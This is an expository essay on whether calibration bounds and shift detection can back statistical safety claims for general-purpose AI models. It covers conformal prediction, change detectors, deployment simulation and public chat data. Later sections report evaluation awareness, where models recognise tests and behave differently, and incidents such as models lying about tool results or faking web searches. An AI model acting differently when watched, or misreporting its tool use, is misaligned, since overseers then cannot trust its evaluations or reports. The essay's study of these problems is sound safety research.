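# Whether shift detection can support statistical guarantees for general-purpose AI models

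## How calibration and monitoring combine into a safety claim

Developers of AI systems sometimes support a safety claim with a statistical bound, such as a failure rate of at most one conversation in a thousand, with 95% confidence. To calculate the bound, the developer collects examples of the system's outputs, a grader (a person or another model) marks each one as a failure or not, and a formula turns the count into an upper bound on the failure rate. This bound applies to the conditions of the test. Those conditions may change once the system is in use, so the developer also monitors live traffic and treats the bound as valid until the traffic looks different.

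The calibrate-then-monitor argument comes from industrial quality control, where engineers have used control charts since around 1930. It suits a machine that does one thing repeatedly, but it is less clear whether it suits a general-purpose AI model. Such a model may be a chatbot that answers any question, or an agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks by running code, sending messages and using other software.

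Take a bank that puts a chatbot on its website. The argument for its safety would run like this:

1. The bank collects conversations and has graders mark each one. These graded examples are the calibration set.
2. From the calibration set it computes a bound on the failure rate, or a threshold that decides which answers the chatbot may give.
3. It assumes that conversations after launch follow the reference distribution, the one that the calibration set is supposed to represent.
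4. A change detector reads the live stream and raises an alarm when the evidence of change passes a threshold.
5. On an alarm, the bank stops the chatbot or collects new graded examples and computes a new bound.

The safety claim depends mostly on the assumption that data in deployment will follow the same distribution as the calibration data. Nobody can check this before launch, so a detector looks for shifts afterwards.

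### Two bounds from calibration data

The simplest bound applies when graders find no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n and is smaller for any higher p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Three thousand conversations without a failure therefore support the claim "at most 0.1%". A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

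In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule of three to fellow surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death. They reminded them that a complication that has not happened in a series may still happen. The same is true of chatbot failures, and bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes three million graded conversations without a failure. The trials must also be independent, so 3,000 conversations with 30 customers about the same mortgage product count as far fewer than 3,000 trials.

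Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through the consequences for safety tests of AI models. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% at the 95% confidence level takes 299 clean trials. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is big enough for that but provides little evidence about rarer harms. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% is 77% as likely to produce a clean run of 520 as a model with a rate of 0.05%. The 3/n rule also covers only the first of Kaur's three conditions for reasoning from a test to deployment, which is that there are enough trials. The other two are that the test inputs represent deployment and that good behaviour extends beyond the particular prompts in the test.

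Split conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers, sized to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, rather than measuring how often the system fails as it stands. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas et al., 2024) describes the procedure, which needs a trained model, a calibration set of n questions with known answers, and a score that is high when an answer fits badly. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the answer. The operator scores the right answer to each calibration question and takes the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the miss rate the operator will tolerate. The answer set for a new question contains every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

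Suppose the bank's chatbot sorts messages by topic, and the correct topics of ten graded messages score 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.30, 0.44, 0.70 and 0.91. With α at 20%, k is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9, and the ninth smallest score is 0.70. The chatbot then keeps every topic with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30. If a new message gets 0.50 for card payments, 0.35 for transfers and 0.15 for loans, the set contains card payments and transfers.

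The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new message is of the same kind as the ten examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the combined ranking. The probability that it takes one of the lowest nine, and so falls within the threshold, is 9/11, or about 82%. In general, the coverage, the fraction of cases in which the set contains the right answer, is at least 1 − α and, when scores do not tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). This holds even for a poor model, though a poor model produces large sets. It also holds for a small calibration set, but the set of answers may then include every option. At α = 5%, for example, the ten examples give k = 11, one more than the number of examples, so the chatbot has to return every topic.

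The 80% is an average over messages and over random draws of the calibration set, so coverage on loan questions alone may be much worse. A particular threshold may also be too low because the calibration set happened to be easy, and protecting against that means accepting a considerably weaker guarantee. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) report that with 100 labelled questions and a target miss rate of 10%, an operator who wants 98.75% confidence in the threshold actually in use must allow for a miss rate of 17.5%.

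### When deployment counts as "the same"

The rank argument requires the calibration and deployment data to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. For the bank, this means that a statistician given the graded conversations and a new one in shuffled order could not tell better than chance which came last. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but dependent data can be too, as long as their order carries no information.

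Ordinary practice can easily break the condition. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists three ways this happens: testers hand-pick calibration items for their difficulty or to test a particular skill, the developer updates the agent after calibration, or an adversary writes queries after seeing the calibration set.

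If deployment data differ only slightly from calibration data, coverage falls only slightly. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds the loss of coverage using the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any single event. For independent data, the loss under ordinary split conformal prediction is at most about twice the average distance between the distributions of the calibration examples and that of the new example. At an average distance of 0.05, coverage could fall from a target of 90% to about 80%. Only the distributions of the scores need to stay close, so the raw text may change more. But the bound is useful only if there is reason to think the distance is small, and the calibration set cannot provide that reason because it contains no deployment data.

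The kind of change matters. Input shift changes which inputs arrive but not the chance of failure on each input. Suppose the bank's chatbot fails on 2% of password questions and 20% of tax questions. When tax questions are a tenth of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 3.8%. In the weeks before the tax deadline they make up half of it, and the rate rises to 11%, though the chatbot answers each question as well as before. Conditional shift changes the chance of failure on the same input. For example, if the bank raises its overdraft fee on 1 July, the chatbot's June answer to a question about the fee becomes wrong, even though customers ask the same question. Either change can be self-caused, which means that the system's outputs alter the data that come later.

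*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) argues that alarms are more useful when they distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. A model that separates its classes well may continue to do so when the mix of inputs changes, and an alarm then costs money without improving safety. An operator who follows this advice has to track the model's failures, which requires graded outputs from deployment as well as from testing.

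### Detecting a change

E. S. Page published the best-known change detector, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954. The bank could run one on graded conversations. Each failure adds 0.98 to a running total, each clean conversation subtracts 0.02, and an alarm goes off when the total reaches 3. The total never drops below zero, so a long clean record cannot delay the alarm by offsetting later failures. It takes 49 clean conversations to cancel one failure, so the total mostly stays near zero for a chatbot with a 1% failure rate. If the rate jumps to 10%, the total rises by 0.08 per conversation on average and passes 3 after roughly 40 conversations.

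Many recent detectors use an e-process, a running measure of evidence that behaves like a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and, before each observation, bets that the system fails more often than its bound allows. While the bound holds, the expected wealth cannot exceed 1, no matter when the gambler stops. Suppose the bound is 10%, and the bet multiplies the wealth by 2.8 after a failure and by 0.8 after a success. At a true failure rate of 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. At 30%, the expected multiplier is 1.4, and the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 20 observations. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, shows that if the bound holds, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever raising a false one, even when checking after every conversation.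 An ordinary significance test, repeated every day, would eventually give a false alarm.

The same construction can test exchangeability itself. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) rank each new score among the scores so far. Under exchangeability every rank is equally likely, which is also the property behind split conformal prediction's coverage, and the gambler bets against it. If exchangeability holds, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 100 and raises a false alarm is at most 1%. However, the wealth shrinks while there is no shift. In the bank's example, it typically loses about a tenth with each observation as long as the failure rate stays at 10%, and if a change comes late, the gambler has to win back all of those losses. Vovk and colleagues therefore use Page's method and compare the current wealth with its lowest earlier value.

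*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) compares two common measures of false alarms. The false-alarm probability is the chance that the detector ever goes off when nothing has changed. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm. A detector with a finite average run length is certain to give a false alarm eventually, and its average can be long even if early false alarms are common. For example, a rule that goes off at the first observation half the time and otherwise waits for 20,000 has an average run length of about 10,000. Ramdas shows that detectors built from e-processes avoid this problem. With a threshold of 10,000, their chance of a false alarm within the first 500 observations is at most 5%. However, a service that fed a million conversations a day to a detector with an average run length of 10,000 would still get about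 a hundred false alarms daily.

Detection delay is the number of observations between a change and its alarm. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay, though in theory only modestly. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the best achievable delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length. In practice, the choice of what to monitor can matter more. Vovk and colleagues trained several models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched the stream to red wines. With the alarm set at a wealth of 100, the median delay ranged from 29 to 720 observations, depending on the model and score.

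Dubey and Huo combine these parts into a complete procedure for a language-model service that answers questions from retrieved documents and returns a set of candidate answers. The operator chooses a configuration, draws fresh labelled questions for it, computes a threshold and a certified limit on the miss rate, deploys, and fixes a bet against the limit before each question arrives. The operator repeats these steps after changing the model or the document collection, but the gambler's wealth carries over, and a single error budget covers every certificate and the alarm. Dubey and Huo tested the procedure by replaying a Qwen2.5 model's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, with a total false-alarm budget of 5%. The alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change, and it never went off in the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change.

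This is about as strong as the calibrate-then-monitor argument gets, and its strength depends on the set-up. The service picks from a finite list of answers, and the monitor can bet only on questions whose correct answer the operator eventually learns. Dubey and Huo expressly exclude open-ended generation from their guarantee.

### What differs for a general-purpose model

General-purpose models are mostly used for open-ended generation, which produces data with a different statistical structure from a set of exam questions. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes each step of use as a triple of the prompt with its context, the response, and any feedback from the user, a tool or the environment. The next prompt may depend on everything before it. A customer who is refused rewords the question, and one who gets a good answer returns with a harder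 question. An agent reads the error message from its last command and tries another. The order of these steps matters, so the record violates the assumption of exchangeability, under which order carries no information. Campos and colleagues find the same difficulty within a single reply, because most language models generate each word based on the words before it.

The thing under test also changes, from an answer on an exam question to an agent's trajectory, which is the whole sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one task. The sequence may be a failure even if each step looks acceptable by itself. In Xie's notation, even the rule that produces responses has a time index, because the developer can change the model, its settings or its document store between steps.

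Xie holds that the failure of exchangeability calls for sequential methods, not for abandoning the argument. Statisticians have long worked with data that depend on their own past, and the methods include conformal prediction adapted to dependent data, error guarantees that remain valid when the data are checked repeatedly, and change detectors run on a score computed from each interaction. The score might be an error rate, a refusal rate or a measure of how often users correct the model. When the detector finds a new regime, the operator may have to suspend the guarantee until recalibration restores it. On this view, calibration and monitoring are a single design problem, in which calibration defines the quantity that matters and monitoring checks whether it has changed.

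The mathematics supports much of this. A betting monitor works without exchangeable data, provided that each bet is fair or unfavorable given everything seen so far whenever the claim under test holds. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) uses this property for a robot whose successive errors depend on one another. It drops the standard offline tests, because their assumptions fail, and keeps the e-process. A chatbot's monitor could have the same protection against false alarms, however its conversations depend on one another.

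The bound being monitored has no such protection. Both the 3/n rule and the conformal threshold require a calibration set that resembles deployment, which is harder to arrange when each step depends on the last. Xie's rule suspends the guarantee only after an alarm, so it doesn't help with conversations between the change and the alarm, or with changes the detector misses. A bank that needs 3,000 newly graded conversations to rebuild the bound has no valid bound until it has them, and it has to start over if its traffic changes again in the meantime.

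### Where the argument can break

The argument from calibration and monitoring to safety can fail because of problems with the reference data, the statistic the detector tracks, the labels, feedback from the system's own actions, or the inference that the system is safe because the detector has raised no alarm.

Reference data are a problem from the first day. The bank can sample last month's conversations with its staff, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable record of uses that do not yet exist, and its existing records come from an older model. Dubey and Huo tested the effect of reusing old records by replacing a deployed model with a weaker one. The new model's miss rate was 8.9% when they calibrated it on fresh questions, within the 10% target, but 15.4% when they reused the outgoing model's scores.

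A detector can catch only changes that affect the statistic it monitors. In the wine experiment by Vovk and colleagues, the score that raised the alarm fastest measured only how far each new wine was from the training examples. It didn't use the quality ratings, so it couldn't show whether the predictions had become worse. On the bank's chatbot, a detector of this type would raise an alarm at tax time but miss the new overdraft fee.

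A detector that monitors failures avoids this, but it depends on the grader, whose accuracy may change. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that an update can change an agent's output style, and with it how often the automatic grader agrees with a more trusted one. Lonkar therefore requires a separate check of the grader for every update. Without that check, the failure rate may appear to fall only because the grader misses more failures in the new style.

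An agent that rewrites files, books appointments or answers other agents influences the inputs it receives next. This feedback undermines the idea that the input distribution exists independently of the system. The calibration set contains none of these effects unless the test reproduced them.

Inferring from a detector's silence that nothing has changed has the weakest theoretical support of these links. The usual theorems only limit the rate of false alarms, so a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies them. Evidence that a detector would have caught a given change must come from separate trials with known changes. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* proposes such trials as part of a safety case, the documented argument that a certifier reads. At the highest of three levels of simulated drift, the robot's monitor crossed its alarm threshold in nine of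 20 runs and raised no alarm in the other 11, although the model had drifted just as far.

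## Where calibration data for a general-purpose model can come from

Before release, the developer of a general-purpose model can get calibration data mainly from a test suite or from traffic to the model that the new one will replace.

### Why a test suite is not a sample of deployment

A random sample of deployment conversations supports a bound on the failure rate because every conversation has the same chance of being included. Test suites are usually put together by selection instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual mix as prompts written by staff, synthetic scenarios, and real conversations chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial. This is sensible for a stress test, which should make rare failures common enough to study, but the resulting failure rate applies only to the suite's own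 mix of prompts.

The distortion is large and uneven. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with each model, include a test made of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe reply to 21% of the harassment prompts in this test. In ChatGPT, its rate of harassing replies was 63 per 100,000, about 330 times lower. For hate speech, the rate in ChatGPT was about 150 times lower than in the test. For non-violent crime, the model had no failures in the test but a rate of 11 per 100,000 in use. No single factor converts test rates into deployment rates, so a developer cannot correct the bound by scaling it.

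A suite also covers only the uses and failures that its designers thought of. It therefore does not meet Kaur's second condition for reasoning from a test to deployment, which is that the test inputs represent deployment.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested an alternative called deployment simulation. The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each message, it keeps only the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix, and the new model writes the next reply. If a user asked GPT-5.2 about a visa, got an answer and then asked about the fee, the simulation keeps both questions and GPT-5.2's first answer, and the new model answers the question about the fee.

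An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of failure that nobody has recorded before, and the developer adds any it wants to track to its list. The developer then freezes a grading prompt for each kind of failure on the list and measures how often each one occurs, which gives the forecast rates. After release, the developer grades the new model's live conversations with the same prompts and compares the resulting rates with the forecast.

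Simulated replies can serve as a calibration set, and the formulas for bounding a failure rate apply to them. The resulting bound covers the new model's failure rate on the old model's conversations, in the laboratory's copy of the production system, and counts only replies the grader flags as failures. The same grader scores both the simulated replies and the real ones they are compared with, so a kind of failure it misses in both would not show up as a forecasting error.

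The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT deployments of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026, and it uses 20 failure categories. Eleven categories concern forbidden content, such as sexual material or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern the model's conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned. A GPT-5 model graded the final reply in each conversation. The team excluded business accounts, the coding agent Codex, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from the programming interface that other companies use to build on the models. The sample therefore includes no conversations from, for example, a bank's chatbot built on that interface.

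The simulation covers one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how users might adapt to the new model over several turns. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April 2026, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The analyses of earlier models were retrospective.

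In the categories that also had a system-card test, 13 changes between successive models were at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), and the system-card tests did so for seven (54%). Three of the tests' six misses were in extremism, where they found no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the tests in 16. The simulation looks better, but the gap between 92% and 54% is a difference of only five cases.

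Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and model. The rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000, so the correlation mostly shows that the simulation gives higher forecasts for common failures than for rare ones. Individual forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

A much cheaper forecast did about as well overall. It assumes that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one did. For GPT-5.4 the simulation beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and the registered test of average accuracy found no advantage (p = 0.66). The simulation earned its keep where behaviour changed. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate moved at least 1.5-fold, and in only three of the other nine. Some of its successes and failures for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies,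 were:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and got the direction wrong.

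A statistical bound on simulated data would not have covered this error. Suppose the forecast was based on 200,000 simulated replies, about the number of conversations that the team sampled from GPT-5.2's deployment. A rate of 1.7 per 100,000 then means three or four failures, and the standard 95% upper bound is below 5 per 100,000. The actual rate was at least seven times higher. The bound accounts only for random sampling error, so a larger simulation would have moved it closer to the incorrect forecast.

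### Where the errors came from

After the release, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator again, this time on prefixes from its own live traffic. The model and the conversations now matched those in deployment, so any remaining gap between the simulated and live failure rates had to come from the environment, meaning the software that generates the replies and the tools the model can call. They then compared these results with the original simulation, which used GPT-5.2's prefixes. Only the prefixes differed between the two simulations, so this comparison measured their effect.

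The largest errors came from an imperfect copy of the production environment. With a perfect copy, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one in production, and they have since fixed this.

That is good for the forecasts, but it exposes a gap in monitoring. An error from the prefixes is an input shift, so a detector that compares incoming conversations with the calibration set might detect it. The environment error works like a conditional shift between the laboratory and deployment, because the same model fails at a different rate on the same conversation. A detector that examines only incoming conversations cannot detect this shift.

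Prefix error cannot be fixed permanently because usage keeps changing. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, weekly failure rates varied more within one earlier model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next. Among the categories that varied most, the change between models was larger. OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts during these periods, so users did not cause all of the variation. Whatever the cause, the failure rate of GPT-5.2 depends on the week in which it is measured. The forecast for GPT-5.4 used prefixes from December and January, and the live measurements began in mid-March. The team now thinks the most recent traffic may be the better choice, even though a longer window covers more kinds of use.

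A developer might widen each forecast by the largest error it has seen in past releases. If releases were exchangeable, the rank argument behind split conformal prediction would give the worst error in the next release a 75% chance of staying within the largest error from three past releases. A 95% chance would require 19 past releases. But releases are hardly exchangeable when the developer changes both the model and the simulator between them.

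### What a replay leaves out

The audit for new kinds of failure has had one success. Run in retrospect, it would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the team searched about 700,000 live conversations and found no new kind of failure. It concluded that none occurs more often than about once in 35,000 replies. This conclusion assumes that there are at most ten new kinds, and that the audit spots every kind with ten or more examples in the sample. Calculator hacking is weak evidence for the second assumption, because it is a single, relatively common behaviour.

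Simulation cannot reliably reveal rarer failures, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but that does not help if a new model has abilities that no old conversation uses. Users who know that GPT-5.2 cannot do a task will not ask for it, so the old traffic contains no examples of the requests they will make once a successor can do it.

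Agents are harder to handle because an agent's next step depends on what its last command returned, and a developer cannot let an unreleased model act on live systems just to find out whether it causes damage. The team therefore had a second language model simulate the tools. The team used about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' Codex sessions, all with the complete state of the code available. The simulator could consult the original trajectory, run commands in a copy of the code, look up past tool responses, and read from network services without changing them.

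To test realism, the team showed a GPT-5.4 judge one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. The original trajectory is less useful to the simulator when the new model takes a very different path. Developers most need to see those cases, because a new model's new failures are likely to occur there. OpenAI has kept using the method for agents, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts misaligned behaviour from internal Codex traffic.

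### Public conversations as a substitute

Only developers have recent private traffic. Regulators, researchers and companies that build on a model need another source. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access in return for agreeing to publication. The team had three newer models write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts missed the actual rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. When the WildChat forecasts were used to predict which of two models would do better, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

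This is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years out of date. A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), extended the comparison to five models and reported a correlation of 0.65. Ninety-five per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate, so a cautious user of WildChat would have to allow that an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000 could actually be 1 in 1,000.

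The data is again weakest for agents. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample have only one or two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to agentic work, which include fabricated facts and lying about tools. That figure comes from raw ratios, which can become enormous when one of the rates is near zero. Their average error over all eight misalignment categories was only 3.6-fold, so a few extreme cases probably explain the larger figure.

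### Models that recognise tests

Representative prompts would not be enough if models behaved differently under test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, and any resulting change in behaviour. It creates a mismatch between calibration and deployment before anyone uses the model.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can tell tests from live use. GPT-5.2 produced transcripts in standard tests, live traffic and simulated deployment, and a separate instance of GPT-5.2 judged whether each transcript came from a test. It flagged 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of tests, compared with 5.38% of live conversations. Most of its verdicts seemed to be based on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Many of the live conversations it flagged came from users who were trying out the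 model or wanted help with schoolwork.

The probability that GPT-5.2 classifies a transcript as a test differs between test and live transcripts by at least 0.989 − 0.054, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least about 0.93. At that distance, the bound of Barber and colleagues guarantees nothing. A conformal threshold from such tests might still hold in deployment, because only the score distributions have to match, but the text of the conversations gives no reason to expect this.

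Simulated deployment comes much closer. Three rates were each within a factor of 2.6 of their live values: how often the verdict was "test", how often the model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test, and how often it discussed the people or systems overseeing the model. However, GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier turns of the conversations in this comparison, whereas in a real forecast a different model writes them.

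In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. The verdicts depended partly on which model had written the transcript. Among real conversations from six models, the writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in scores. When the judging model rewrote up to nine of the last messages, that share stayed between 8% and 11%. A replay thus keeps traces of the older model, although successive models from one developer may be similar enough for this to do little harm.

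Li and colleagues' main result in EvalDetectBench is that all 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models' AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript scores as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, or may not act on it.

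### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, looked for effects on behaviour in open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. Of 37 models, 24 recognised tests better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714. Much of this performance came from sensitivity to format. When the researchers separated a prompt's format from its purpose, the best AUROC fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well dropped to chance.

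Framing changed how the models handled harmful requests. One model refused outright in 16.5% of cases when told that a situation was real and in 10.7% when told that the same situation was hypothetical. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the reply, which is the pattern that safety researchers worry about. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when they were told that the situation was real. Both statements may simply make the request sound more serious, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a model believing it is being tested.

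A more direct intervention produced the opposite result. Nayan and colleagues found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that distinguishes tests from deployment, and they strengthened or weakened it. This changed the success rate of harmful requests by up to 7.5 percentage points, while random changes of the same size had no such effect. The model became safer when they pushed it towards "deployment" and less safe when they pushed it towards "test". Nayan and colleagues describe benchmark scores as optimistic, but this evidence suggests that a bound from tests could be too high as well as too low. That may be a bigger problem for a calibration set, because a developer who does not know the sign of the error cannot correct for it with a one-sided safety margin.

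Evidence on larger models comes mainly from their developers. Li and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate at which the model mentioned a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also count Anthropic's system cards among the studies in which manipulating the internal signal changed safety-relevant behaviour. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. At least one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the results would have been unreliable, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026).

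Discarding the tests in which a model mentions being tested would not solve the problem, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues examined six open-weight models and could distinguish tests from ordinary prompts by each model's internal activity. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to a set of test prompts gave no hint of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which replies did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also discusses unspoken awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes on that card, reports that about 29% of transcripts showed internal signs that the model suspected a test, mostly without saying so.

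### What a change detector makes of the mismatch

A detector needs a baseline, and neither of the obvious choices reveals whether the failure bound still holds.

Suppose the baseline is the test suite, and the detector tracks whether GPT-5.2 judges each conversation to be a test. GPT-5.2 labels at least 98.9% of the suite's conversations as tests and 94.6% of live conversations as not tests, so a "not a test" verdict is 86 times as likely in live traffic as in the suite. An e-process that bets on this difference rises from 1 to 86 at the first such verdict, passing an alarm threshold of 20. In about 95% of launches, the alarm would go off on the first live conversation. It would go off just as fast for a model that behaves identically in tests and in use, so the operator would learn nothing about safety from it.

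Using the first weeks of live traffic as the baseline instead does not reveal the difference between the test suite and live use, because that difference is already present when the baseline period begins. About 5% of conversations look like tests both during that period and afterwards, so the detector raises no alarm as long as usage stays the same. But the failure bound still comes from the test suite. The model could fail three times as often with real users as it did under test, from the first day, without triggering an alarm.

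The operator can grade a random sample of live conversations and compare the failure rate with the bound. If the grader is reliable and failures are common enough to count, this can show that the bound has been exceeded even if the operator hasn't detected how live conversations differ from the calibration data. However, the evidence for safety then comes from deployment, after users have already encountered the failures.

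Simulated deployment narrows the gap between the two baselines because the prefixes give the detector a baseline from real use, and the failure rate comes from the same conversations. It does not remove the environment error, which the detector misses, or the drift in usage since the developer took the sample. OpenAI uses simulated deployment as an additional signal in its safety review before release, alongside targeted tests and deliberate attacks by its own testers, according to a post with the same title as the paper.

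### The price of a separate guarantee for each use

Even a perfect sample of past traffic gives a bound only on the average failure rate, so anyone who relies on the model for one purpose, such as checking drug doses, needs a separate bound for that purpose. Separate bounds also protect against some input shifts, because each bound still holds when the mix of uses changes.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how much data this takes. They consider a gate that releases an output only when the system seems confident enough, and otherwise withholds it or passes the case to a person. For each group of uses, they aim to certify that at least 90% of the released outputs are correct, with at most a 5% chance that any certificate across all the groups is wrong. They set availability, the probability that the data yield a certificate for a group that meets the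 90% standard, at 80%.

With one group and a true error rate of 5%, the calculation gives a sample size of 179 graded outputs. The group passes if graders find at most 11 errors among them. If the true error rate were 10%, the group would pass less than 5% of the time, which keeps false certificates rare. At a true rate of 5%, it would pass about 81% of the time.

More groups raise the chance of a false certificate, so each group has to pass a stricter test. With fifty groups, the 5% risk is divided among fifty certificates, leaving 0.1% for each. Each group then needs 450 graded outputs, with at most 26 errors among them. With five hundred groups, each needs 600. The number needed per group grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the total rises from 179 for one group to 22,500 for fifty and 300,000 for five hundred.

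The distance between the true error rate and the limit matters far more. If the true rate is 9% instead of 5%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407 graded outputs, or about 670,000 in all. The gap to the 10% limit is then one fifth as wide, and the required sample size grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. A developer does not know the true rates in advance, so it may grade 450 outputs for every use and find that the uses closest to the limit fail to get a certificate, even though a certificate would be most informative for them.

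These figures count only the outputs that the gate releases. If it releases half of its outputs and a use makes up 0.1% of traffic, the developer has to search about 900,000 conversations to find 450 released examples. A limit of 10% errors is also loose for a safety claim. If the limit is 0.1% and there are fifty uses, the formula behind the rule of three requires about 6,900 conversations per use without a failure, compared with about 3,000 in total for one overall bound.

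Merging uses into larger groups reduces the data needed but makes the certificates less meaningful. Priye and colleagues tested merging on a public set of requests to a conversational assistant, covering 18 scenarios. When they allowed merging only within a scenario, the share of traffic with a certificate fell by 17 to 25 percentage points. On average, fewer than six of the 18 scenarios received any certificate. The quality of the system also limits what can be certified. For an agent making single tool calls with the Qwen2.5-14B model, they could certify all the traffic at a target of 70% correct, but almost none at 90%.

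As Priye and colleagues stress, every certificate holds only for the distribution of its certification sample. The developer must also define the groups before drawing that sample. A bank can list what its customers ask about, but users of a general-purpose model keep finding new purposes for it after release. Each new purpose has no certificate until the developer has noticed it, collected examples and graded them.

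## Detecting change in open-ended text

Every change detector tests a null hypothesis, which describes the data when there is nothing to report. Usually the hypothesis is that nothing has changed at all. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of the field, defines this as the data having the same distribution at any two points in time. The traffic of a general-purpose model never meets this condition for long, because people ask different things on Mondays, before exams and after elections. A sensitive detector that runs for long enough will therefore reject the hypothesis whether or not the model has become less safe.

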